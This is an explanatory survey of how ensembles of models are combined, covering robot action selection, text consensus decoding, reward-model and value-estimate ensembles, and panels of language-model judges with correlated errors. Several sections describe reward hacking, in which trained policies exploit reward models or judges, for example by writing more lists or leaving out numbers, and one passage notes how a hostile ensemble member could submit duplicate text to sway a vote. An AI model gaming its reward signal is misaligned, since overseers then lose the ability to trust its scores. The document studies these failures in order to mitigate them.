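In *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw eight action sequences from one model, compute the path each would produce, and sort the paths into clusters. A cluster's score is its share of the samples multiplied by a factor that shrinks as its paths spread out. The method takes the medoid of the highest-scoring cluster, which is the path with the smallest total distance to the others in that cluster. Unlike a mean, a medoid is always one of the members' own outputs. The method then determines how much of the sequence to carry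 out before the robot looks again. It succeeded in 84.6% of attempts on real tasks, against 79.2% for the best fixed length, but Chen and colleagues did not test the choice of cluster by itself. They also warn that the method cannot catch a wrong movement that the model produces consistently.

A robot that plans ahead has several predictions for each moment, because each plan overlaps with earlier ones. Lin, Taherin and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Model Optimization for Real-Time Robotic Manipulation*, compare the newest prediction with the seven before it. They split the eight by whether they point in a similar direction to the newest, and average the larger group. This method succeeded 64.5% of the time, against 61.6% for averaging all the predictions and 47.1% for using only the newest. One weakness is that predictions that differ from the newest can also differ from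 each other. If the newest points straight ahead, three point left and three point right, the larger group contains both sides, and its average is close to the middle again.

A plain vote works for some parts of an action. *RoboMonkey* (2025) uses one for the gripper, which can only open or close. For the arm's movement, it fits a bell curve to the sampled actions, draws new actions from the curve, and uses a reward model to choose among them. If the samples form two distant clusters, a single bell curve peaks between them, so avoiding a bad movement depends on the reward model.

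These methods all combine samples from one model. *Compose Your Policies!* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines two or three separately trained diffusion policies. At every refinement step, each policy computes a direction in which to change the unfinished movement, and the method follows a weighted average of these directions. This is roughly the same as multiplying the policies' probabilities, so it favours movements to which all of them give a fairly high probability. In one group of two-armed tasks, a policy using camera images succeeded 46% of the time, one using 3D measurements 65%, and the two combined 70%. The reported figures use the best of the weights tried on each task, which tends to inflate the gain.

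In a hammer task, the image policy never succeeded and the other policy succeeded 76% of the time. Giving the failing policy a weight of 10% lowered success to 61%, and larger weights lowered it further. The method relies on the policies sharing a mode. If one policy's commands form a bell curve around −0.75 and the other's form an equally wide one around 0.75, multiplying them with equal weights gives a bell curve around 0, where the obstacle is.

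Agreement can also favour doing nothing. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) used models that predict what the camera will see after each movement. They combined the predictions of several candidates into one and chose the candidate closest to it, which raised success from 66.6% to 67.3% on one set of tasks and from 90.2% to 93.0% on another. But when a robot had stalled, the model correctly predicted an unchanging scene, so some failed attempts looked more reliable than successful ones when judged by how well the predictions matched what happened.

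### Choosing among texts

Texts raise the same difficulty as steering commands. A common technique for language models, self-consistency, samples many answers to one question and returns the most common final result. This works when the result is a number or a letter. For translations, summaries and explanations, the usual substitute is to return the candidate most similar to all the others:

$$\hat{y}=\underset{y_i}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\;\sum_{j\neq i}\operatorname{sim}(y_i,y_j)$$

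The similarity, sim, might be the share of words two texts have in common or a score from a model that compares meanings. In machine translation, this technique is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. It treats every other candidate as a possible correct answer, so the text with the highest average similarity has the lowest expected error, or risk.

Suppose five models explain a power cut. Three give versions of "a tree fell on the line", one blames a transformer, and one blames a digger that cut a cable. Suppose also that the similarity is 0.8 between any two of the tree answers and 0.1 between all other pairs. Each tree answer has a total of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.8, and the other two have 0.4 each, so the rule returns one of the tree answers. Nobody has to decide which wordings count as the same.

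This is the medoid again, because the highest total similarity is the lowest total distance. For an odd number of single numbers and ordinary distance, the medoid is the median. Among the five steering commands, −0.70 has the smallest total distance to the others, 3.0. For texts, most similarity measures reach zero once two texts have nothing in common, so a wildly different answer does no more harm than a moderately different one. The density rule also maximizes total similarity, using a similarity that falls quickly as distance grows.

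The choice of similarity therefore matters as much as the width of the window. Suppose two answers blame the tree, two blame the transformer, and a fifth says that it was probably a tree or a transformer. Let the similarity be 0.8 between answers that blame the same thing, 0.1 between answers that blame different things, and 0.5 between the fifth answer and each of the others. The fifth answer's total is then 2.0, while each of the others has 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The vague answer wins, much as a fifth controller that output 0 could set the median. If any similarity below 0.6 counts as zero, the vague answer has no support, and the two specific explanations tie. Counting shared words is also risky, because "The bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" have almost all their words in common.

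A cluster of similar wrong answers can make the rule choose wrongly. If the transformer was to blame, the three tree answers still win. The wrong cluster doesn't need a majority. Suppose three correct answers use different words, with a similarity of 0.3 to one another, and two wrong answers are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.95. If all other pairs have a similarity of 0.1, each correct answer totals 0.8 and each wrong one 1.25. Two members outvote three, as the two close right-hand commands did when the left-hand ones were spread out. A hostile member that controls two of the five answers can exploit this by submitting the same text twice. Consensus sampling limits the risk from a hostile minority of models, but it needs every member's probability for each text, whereas the similarity rule needs only the texts.

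## Reward and value estimates used as training targets

Members' scores can also serve as a training target. For example, developers improve a language model by scoring its answers with reward models and adjusting it to write more of what scores highly. A biased member does more harm here than in a single decision, because training searches a vast number of possible outputs for high scores and so finds the ones that the member overrates. The combined score then keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which is called reward hacking or overoptimisation.

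### How searching turns noise into bias

The simplest search is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose five unbiased reward models score 100 equally good answers. Their noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point for four of the models and 5 points for the fifth. The mean of the five scores is right on average for an answer picked at random, but about 2.7 points too high for the answer with the highest mean. The fifth model contributes 86% of that excess. If it were as accurate as the others, the excess would be 1.1 points.

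The excess grows with the size of the search. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that if the errors have no heavy tails, the chosen answer's mean score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

plus any constant offset that applies to every answer. Here v is the variance of the mean's error (1.16 in the example) and K is the number of candidates. The limit is 3.3 points for 100 candidates and 4.6 for 10,000.

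Training can go much further than best-of-n. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence, which is larger the more two probability distributions differ. If training worked perfectly, it would end with the policy

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

where π_base(y) is the original probability of answer y, r(y) is its score and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one of five reward models overrates an answer by 10 points, so that the mean is 2 points too high. With λ = 1, the answer becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times too likely compared with a correctly scored one, and with λ = 0.5 about 55 times. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the gap between training on the true reward and on a faulty one grows exponentially with the size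 of the error and with 1/λ. They also proved that averaging more reward models closes the gap if the errors are unbiased, but not if the models share them.

### Optimists and pessimists

Suppose answer A deserves a score of 6 and answer B a score of 4. Five reward models agree on this, except that one of them makes a mistake. In one case it is an optimist and gives B a score of 20. In the other it is a pessimist and gives A a score of 0. Developers mostly use one of these rules:

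- the mean of the scores
- the median
- the minimum, also called worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which lowers the score when the models disagree. Some researchers subtract a multiple of the variance instead.

| Rule | Optimist: A | Optimist: B | Choice | Pessimist: A | Pessimist: B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 7.2 | B | 4.8 | 4 | A |
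| Median | 6 | 4 | A | 6 | 4 | A |
| Minimum | 6 | 4 | A | 0 | 4 | B |
| Mean − 1 standard deviation | 6 | 0.8 | A | 2.4 | 4 | B |
| Mean − 0.25 standard deviations | 6 | 5.6 | A | 4.2 | 4 | A |

Taking the minimum of the models' estimates protects against one model that scores too high, but lets one model that scores too low determine the result. The median avoids both problems, but is more likely to overrate a bad answer when there are many answers to search. Suppose each of five models independently overrates any given bad answer 10% of the time. Among 1,000 bad answers, three or more models will overrate about nine, which is enough to make the median too high for those answers. The minimum is too high only if all five models overrate the same answer, and there is only a 1% chance of that happening for any of the 1,000. A thorough search will therefore almost certainly find a bad answer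 that the median overrates, but probably none that the minimum overrates.

Letting one low estimate veto an answer also does less harm in a search than in a choice between two answers. If each model underrates 10% of good answers, taking the minimum rejects 41% of them, but the search can still use the rest. The harm is large when good answers are rare or when a pessimistic model consistently underrates one kind of good answer, such as a correct but unusual solution.

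If one model of five differs by D from four that agree, the mean moves by 0.2D and the standard deviation is 0.4 times the size of D. Subtracting more than 0.5 standard deviations from the mean therefore makes a lone high score lower the combined score. In the table, B scores 0.8, although no model gave it less than 4. The same happens if the lone high score is correct.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are versions of one formula:

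$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

The formula comes from imagining an opponent who shifts weight towards the models with the lowest scores but incurs a penalty, scaled by β, for moving away from equal weights. A large β keeps the weights close to equal, so the formula approaches the mean as β grows. It approaches the minimum as β approaches 0. If the possible scores follow a bell curve, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. With β = 10, it gives A the higher value in both cases of the example, 6 to 5.74 and 4.48 to 4.

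With the formula, one model that scores too high can raise the combined score by at most β log(n/(n − 1)), or 2.2 points for five models and β = 10, but one that scores too low can lower it without limit. If β is small, the variance penalty can push the combined score below the lowest score that any model gave. Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate more than the mean and a rough variance. Their paper is purely theoretical and does not test this advice.

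### The 2023 experiment with simulated human judgement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, made the first systematic test of such rules for language models. Human judgement is expensive to collect, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead. It compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and they trained much smaller reward models on its choices. To imitate disagreement among human raters, they flipped 25% of the choices in half of the tests. The five members of each ensemble used the same data and pre-trained model and differed only in their random seeds. The policy was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, which was small even in 2023.

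With best-of-n and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules for combining reward models (the mean, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance) did better than a single reward model. The final score from the 7-billion-parameter model was up to about 30% higher with correct labels and up to about 75% higher with flipped ones. With flipped labels, the mean led to overoptimisation, as the true score began to fall beyond a certain amount of search. The true score did not fall with the minimum or the variance penalty.

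Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The minimum and the variance penalty each reduced overoptimisation, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to the original model that it improved much less. The mean may have been weaker because the policy trained against it moved towards answers that some members scored far higher than others did. With flipped labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold during training against the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty.

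### Why separate pre-training protects better

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a less encouraging result using human preferences. They pre-trained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model on human preferences with five different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. They compared ensembles whose members were pre-trained separately with ensembles whose members shared pre-training and differed only in fine-tuning.

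The 25 models' accuracy on familiar data was usually within a percentage point of one another, but they disagreed when scoring the best of many new answers. In one test, the largest reward models each chose the best of 64 summaries of Reddit posts. On average, a model scored its own choice 0.25 points higher than models with the same pre-training, and 0.53 points higher than models with different pre-training. Comparing models with the same pre-training therefore exposed only about half as much overrating as comparing models with different pre-training.

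The likely reason is that preference data cover only a narrow range of answers. A reward model's scores for unusual answers depend heavily on the features it learned in pre-training. Members that share those features tend to extrapolate in the same way, so they overrate the same unusual answers, which are the ones that training finds.

The table shows the results of training an assistant with reinforcement learning against the smallest reward models, as scored by a much larger reward model. The ensembles averaged their members' rewards. A lower penalty lets the policy move further from the original model.

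| KL penalty | One reward model | Five, shared pre-training | Five, separate pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Separate pre-training delayed the collapse, but the score still fell at the lowest penalty. The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the small ones, so it probably shared some of their errors. A different language model, which was not trained on those preferences, found more reward hacking in another version of the test.

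The combining rule mattered less than the choice of members. When the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, the pick of an ensemble with separate pre-training beat the original model's answer 90.0% of the time with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus one standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. An ensemble with shared pre-training reached 87.3% with the mean, and a single model 85.3%. The cautious rules did slightly better only for the smaller reward models on summaries. Coste and colleagues may have seen a larger benefit from caution partly because they searched up to 12,500 answers instead of 64 and added wrong labels.

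Eisenstein and colleagues also had to deal with arbitrary offsets in the reward models' scores, which can make the median and the minimum ineffective. A reward model learns from comparisons, so only the difference between two scores for the same prompt matters. A model could add 10 to its score for every answer to a prompt and fit the data equally well. The minimum would then be the lowest score from the other models. If a model subtracted 10 instead, the minimum would always be that model's score. The team therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

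Even separate pre-training did not remove errors that all members shared. About 8% of the answers in the assistant's preference data were lists, and raters preferred them no more often than other answers. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries and led the model to copy longer passages. Training for factual accuracy instead made summaries shorter and led the model to leave out numbers, which is a simple way to avoid mistakes. Far from the training data, all members can be wrong in the same way, so they hardly disagree, and a penalty on disagreement has little effect.

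### The minimum over learned value estimates

Reinforcement learning with Q-functions has the same problem, and there the error compounds. To learn the value of an action, an agent adds the reward it received to its own estimate of the next state's value. Q-learning usually overestimates the value of the best action in that state, and this error carries over into the value of the earlier action.

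Suppose every action has a true value of 0, the agent always has three actions to choose from, and its value estimates have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then about 0.85 too high on average. With a discount factor of 0.95, this error builds up over many steps to 0.85 × 0.95/(1 − 0.95), or about 16.

A common remedy, which the 2018 algorithm TD3 made popular, is to train two or more Q-functions and learn from the lowest of their estimates:

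$$\text{target}=r+\gamma\,\min_i Q_i(s',a')$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy would take there. An action gets a high value only if every Q-function gives it one. In the example, if the agent picks the action with the first Q-function and uses the lower of two independent estimates as its value, the average error falls from +0.85 to −0.18 and the accumulated error from +16 to −3.5. The minimum is used as a training target, whereas an ensemble can use the average of its Q-functions to choose an action. In practice, the Q-functions learn from the same experience and the same targets, so their errors are correlated and the minimum corrects less of the overestimation.

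Taking the minimum of several estimates makes the targets too cautious. If there is only one possible action, a single estimate has no upward bias because the agent has no choice to make, but the minimum of two estimates is 0.56 too low on average, which accumulates to about −11. The accumulated error is −22 with five estimates and −29 with ten. One compromise is to train many Q-functions and take the minimum of only two, picked at random for each target.

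Underestimates usually do less damage than overestimates because the agent doesn't seek out actions it undervalues, but this also makes the underestimates hard to correct. Suppose a familiar action is worth 0 and an unfamiliar one 0.8, and their estimates have standard deviations of 0.2 and 2. The minimum of two estimates then averages −0.11 for the familiar action and −0.33 for the unfamiliar one. The agent tends to avoid the better action, so it rarely collects the experience that would raise that action's estimate. Taking the minimum is more useful when an agent learns from recorded data, because the agent cannot test whether a high estimate is correct.

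An agent can subtract a penalty for uncertainty instead of using the minimum estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's mean estimated value according to how much the members of an ensemble disagree and, separately, how much three simulated human raters disagree. The second penalty covers cases where the goal is unclear.

### Language models as judges during training

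Many developers now use language models as judges that score answers during training, but relying on a single judge is risky. In the experiments of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies learned to write answers that exploited their judges, and these answers also scored well on common benchmarks. The paper suggests using several judges as one remedy.

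Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether averaging is enough. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using judges that scored its answers against a list of criteria. On a medical benchmark, the model scored 0.257 before training, 0.338 after training with one judge, and 0.296 after training with the other. Training with the mean of both gave 0.307, so averaging again did worse than the best member.

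They then removed answers for which the two judges' scores differed by more than 30% of the scale, about 5% of the total. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each removed answer received the average reward of the remaining answers, so it had no effect on training. This raised the score to 0.347. With a different pair of judges, also giving more weight to the judge that was more certain of its rating raised it to 0.364.

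The result depends strongly on the threshold. On a sample of 1,000 questions, the score was 0.330 with the 30% threshold, 0.273 with 35% and 0.314 with no removal. Such jumps suggest that differences between training runs play a part. The researchers also chose the threshold on questions from the same benchmark that they used for the final score, which favours the threshold they selected. On a science test, where they kept the validation questions separate, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that removing disputed answers can discard a valid warning when only one judge detects a dangerous medical error.

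Afrin and Shihab divide a judge's error into a part that all judges share and a part specific to that judge. Disagreement between judges measures only the specific part, which averaging already reduces. Afrin and Shihab also proved that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can detect a shared error, because the scores would be the same if the answers really were that good. Only outside evidence, such as a check against the correct answer, can distinguish a shared error from good answers.

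One experiment compared six rules for choosing an answer, using five judges that each scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The answers came from a weak language model, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems. The minimum, the uncertainty penalty and a weighting based on the judges' past errors each did so for 13, and the best single judge did so for nine. A difference of one problem is not evidence that any rule is better. The benefit of using several judges was clearer, because five judges overstated the quality of the chosen answers significantly less than a single judge did.

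### Pessimistic ensembles without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It can still overoptimise, because the trained model contains an implied reward for each answer, which rises as training raises that answer's probability. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applied the minimum rule to these implied rewards.

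Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into L separate parts and trains one policy on each. The combined policy gives an answer a the probability

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(a)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\;\pi_\ell(a)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell}$$

where π_ℓ(a) is the probability from member ℓ. The correction ζ_ℓ subtracts a member's average implied reward on data that it did not train on. It removes the same arbitrary offset that Eisenstein and colleagues had to control.

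An exact version draws complete answers from one member and accepts each with a probability that depends on the minimum, much like consensus sampling. It takes longer when the members disagree. A faster version applies the rule one token at a time.

Barla and colleagues compared the faster version with two other cautious training methods, one using χ²PO and the other using DPO plus ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. The table shows how often each trained model's answer beat the original model's.

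| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These are each method's best results at any point in training. Plain DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, while PEPO levelled off once it had enough members. Two members were enough for the 7-billion-parameter models, and the Llama model needed three. Adding more members made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each member learned from less data. The proof contains the same trade-off, since the ensemble needs enough members for the minimum to be reliably cautious, but the error in the estimates grows with their number. The proof covers only a finite list of prompts and answers, so the evidence for real language models is experimental.

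## Shared errors and members that influence each other

Averages, votes, medians and distance-based rules all depend on most members being sound and on their errors being largely unrelated. Suppose the five steering controllers all learned from recordings made with a crooked camera, so that each steers about 2 degrees too far to the right. Every rule then gives a result that is off by about 2 degrees. If an engineer replaces one of the five with a correct controller, the median is still off by about 2 degrees, and Krum treats the correct controller as the outlier.

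### How correlation limits an average

Errors can also overlap only partly. Suppose each of n members has an error variance of s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the noise formula of Lindenberg and colleagues, here rearranged to show its limit:

$$\frac{ns^2+n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2}=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

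The second term in the brackets shrinks as members join, but the first stays the same, so the variance cannot fall below rs². We can treat each member's error as the sum of a part that all members share, with variance rs², and a part of its own. Averaging reduces only the members' own parts. If s is 1 degree and r is 0.391, the average of nine members has a typical error of 0.68 degrees, and the average of infinitely many still has an error of 0.63. The average of nine independent members would have an error of 0.33.

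Averaging does not reduce a constant bias that all members share, and this bias does not show up in the correlation r. If five controllers all pull 2 degrees to the right and otherwise have independent noise, r is 0 and the average is still 2 degrees off. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) therefore separates the errors of a group of evaluators into a shared bias, a bias that varies between evaluators, and noise. Averaging leaves the shared bias unchanged, reduces the varying bias only to a limit set by its correlation, and removes independent noise.

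The effective number of votes is the number of independent members whose average would have the same variance. Setting s² divided by this number equal to the formula above gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For nine judges with r = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6.

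Majority votes have a similar limit. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models a member as wrong when the sum of a shared difficulty and an individual random term crosses a threshold. Suppose half the variance of this sum comes from the shared difficulty, and each member is correct 70% of the time on questions with two answers. As members are added, the accuracy of the majority vote approaches only 77%. If the members were independent, it would approach 100% by Condorcet's theorem, and three members would be enough to reach 78.4%.

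### Nine judges worth two votes

Developers often use a panel of language models to grade answers or label data, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The models judged 1,000 items from each of three data sets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

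| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of nine, majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single member | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Prediction for independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Average correlation of errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |

The prediction for independent votes comes from a simulation. Each simulated judge voted independently but confused one answer with another at the same rates as the real judge, measured separately for easy, medium and hard items. The real panel fell 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 percentage points short of this prediction. On MNLI, shared difficulty explained less than 7% of the shortfall.

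All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, while the simulation predicts fewer than one such item. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Better weighting hardly helped, because it only redistributes influence among judges that mostly fail on the same items. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on items with known answers raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Estimating each judge's reliability only from the pattern of agreement among judges lowered the MNLI score to 70.7% but raised the AlphaNLI score to 89.5%. That closed about 11% of the gap on AlphaNLI, the best result of any stable method. Weights chosen to offset correlated errors closed 21% of the gap on a fourth data set but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

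Rewording the prompt and changing the order of the labels made almost no difference to the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. The panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Disagreement among people, which makes the most common human answer an unreliable standard, could therefore explain part of the correlation, but not all of it.

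### Agreement on wrong answers across hundreds of models

The overlap extends far beyond these nine models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the first, when both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. On the second, the average was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

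Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same pattern with a different measure of similarity. Replacing weak members with strong ones therefore makes errors rarer, but a larger share of the remaining errors is common to the whole ensemble.

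Models also make correlated errors in numerical forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1 independent people.

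Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of r, the rate of false agreement is

$$p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation r between their errors is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping r at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.36 for pairs of models within a family and 0.26 for pairs across families, using simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. The false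 agreement they measured fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

### Adding judges and choosing them

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement on the same three tasks with 32 judges and found that the effective number of votes was still only 2.0 to 2.2. This count depends only on whether each judge was right or wrong. A researcher may instead want the panel's votes to match the split among people, such as 60% for one answer, 30% for another and 10% for the third. By that standard, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people picked at random, and Li and colleagues estimate that doubling the panel would add the equivalent of about 0.1 person.

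Choosing which judges to include helped more than enlarging the panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two, looking for a panel that was both more accurate and more varied. The judges they removed ranked in the top six for individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Li and colleagues selected and scored the panels on the same items, so some of this small gain is probably luck.

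The effective number of votes is exact for the variance of an average but only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority vote, because it uses only correlations between pairs. Suppose three members are each wrong half the time and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair, so the formula gives three effective votes. If all three fail on a quarter of the questions and exactly one fails on each of the rest, the majority is right 75% of the time. If all three succeed on a quarter of the questions and exactly two fail on each of the rest, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

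Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, recommends measuring how often all members fail together. Any rule that returns one of the members' answers must be wrong on those questions, which limits its accuracy. Chen gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Combining models rarely beat the best single model unless something indicated which model suited which question.

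### Why panels still beat a large judge

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They had three small models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, vote on whether answers to factual questions were correct. They compared the panel with GPT-4, a much larger model that cost more than seven times as much to use. The table gives agreement with human judges on three sets of questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

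| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average member of the panel | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Most of the panel's lead over GPT-4 comes from its individual members, since each one beat GPT-4 by itself on the first two sets. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions also depended on the prompt. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725.

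The two studies are compatible. Verga and colleagues' panel beat its average member by 0.02 to 0.03 on every set but was only about level with its best member. Kohli's panel was level with its best member on MNLI and well behind it on SNLI, where one judge was far ahead of the others. A panel thus protects a user who does not know which judge is best from picking a poor one. The best judge also changes with the task. In Kohli's tests it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A user with enough human-labelled examples to identify the best judge for the task may do better using that judge alone.

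A panel with a low effective number of votes can still outperform its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 judge configurations, made from several models and prompts, to check product data. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed every individual configuration. The correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so a new family added more than a new prompt.

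If the direction of a shared error is known, a different voting threshold can offset it. Language models that check other models' answers tend to approve too many. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) used 14 such models to estimate the quality of six others whose answers people had also checked. With a simple majority, the largest error in these estimates was 14.8%. Rejecting an answer whenever at least four of the 14 objected reduced the largest error to 2.8%, after the researchers had repaired gaps in the data. The same rule would increase the error if the checking models tended to reject too many answers.

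### When the outlier is right

In the *Beyond Consensus* test, a minority that objects is often right, but in other settings nobody knows in advance whether to trust a minority. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three language models discussed 1,754 questions and then voted. They split two to one on 686 of the questions, and the dissenter was correct in 175 of those splits, about a quarter. Always following the dissenter would be a poor rule, but always overruling it gets those 175 questions wrong, a tenth of the total.

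The outputs alone do not show whether an outlier is informed or biased. Suppose four controllers use cameras and a fifth uses radar, and in fog only the radar detects a person on the road. A median, a trimmed mean, Krum and a vote all discard the fifth controller's output.

Whether four cameras that report a clear road should outvote a radar that reports a person depends on how much the cameras' errors overlap. Suppose a clear road and a person on it are equally likely, each camera is right 90% of the time, and the radar is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the cameras' reports multiply the odds of a clear road by 9⁴ = 6,561 and the radar's report divides them by 19, so the road is almost certainly clear. But if the cameras always agree because fog blinds all four at once, their reports together multiply the odds by only 9. The odds of a clear road are then 9 to 19, so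 the probability that someone is on the road is 68%. Ignoring correlation makes an ensemble too confident in its majority and less accurate than expected.

Groups that divide up the evidence depend most on their outliers. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) gave several language-model specialists different parts of the evidence for a question, and a coordinator combined their findings. Removing a specialist with essential evidence changed the answer to 10 of the 21 questions that the group had answered correctly. They note that an honest specialist can be an outlier because of the evidence it has seen, so they test rules such as Krum in this setting before trusting them.

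### Evidence from outside the ensemble

As Afrin and Shihab proved for judges, the members' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Distinguishing an informed outlier from a biased one also takes outside evidence, most directly the outlier's accuracy on labelled examples that no member saw in training. The useful measure is how often it is right when it disagrees with the rest, since a member can be excellent on average and wrong whenever it dissents. Such cases are scarce. If a member dissents alone on 5% of inputs, 1,000 labelled examples contain about 50 dissents. If it is right in 30 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, so even 1,000 examples may not settle whether to follow it.

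Known differences in training data or sensors can help set the members' weights before any test. If only the fifth controller learned from drives in snow, its output should get extra weight when it disagrees with the others on a snowy road, but not on a dry one. If the other four are copies of one model with small changes, their agreement should get less weight on every road. Such differences can also be a reason to give the fifth controller less weight, for example if it learned from data of doubtful origin.

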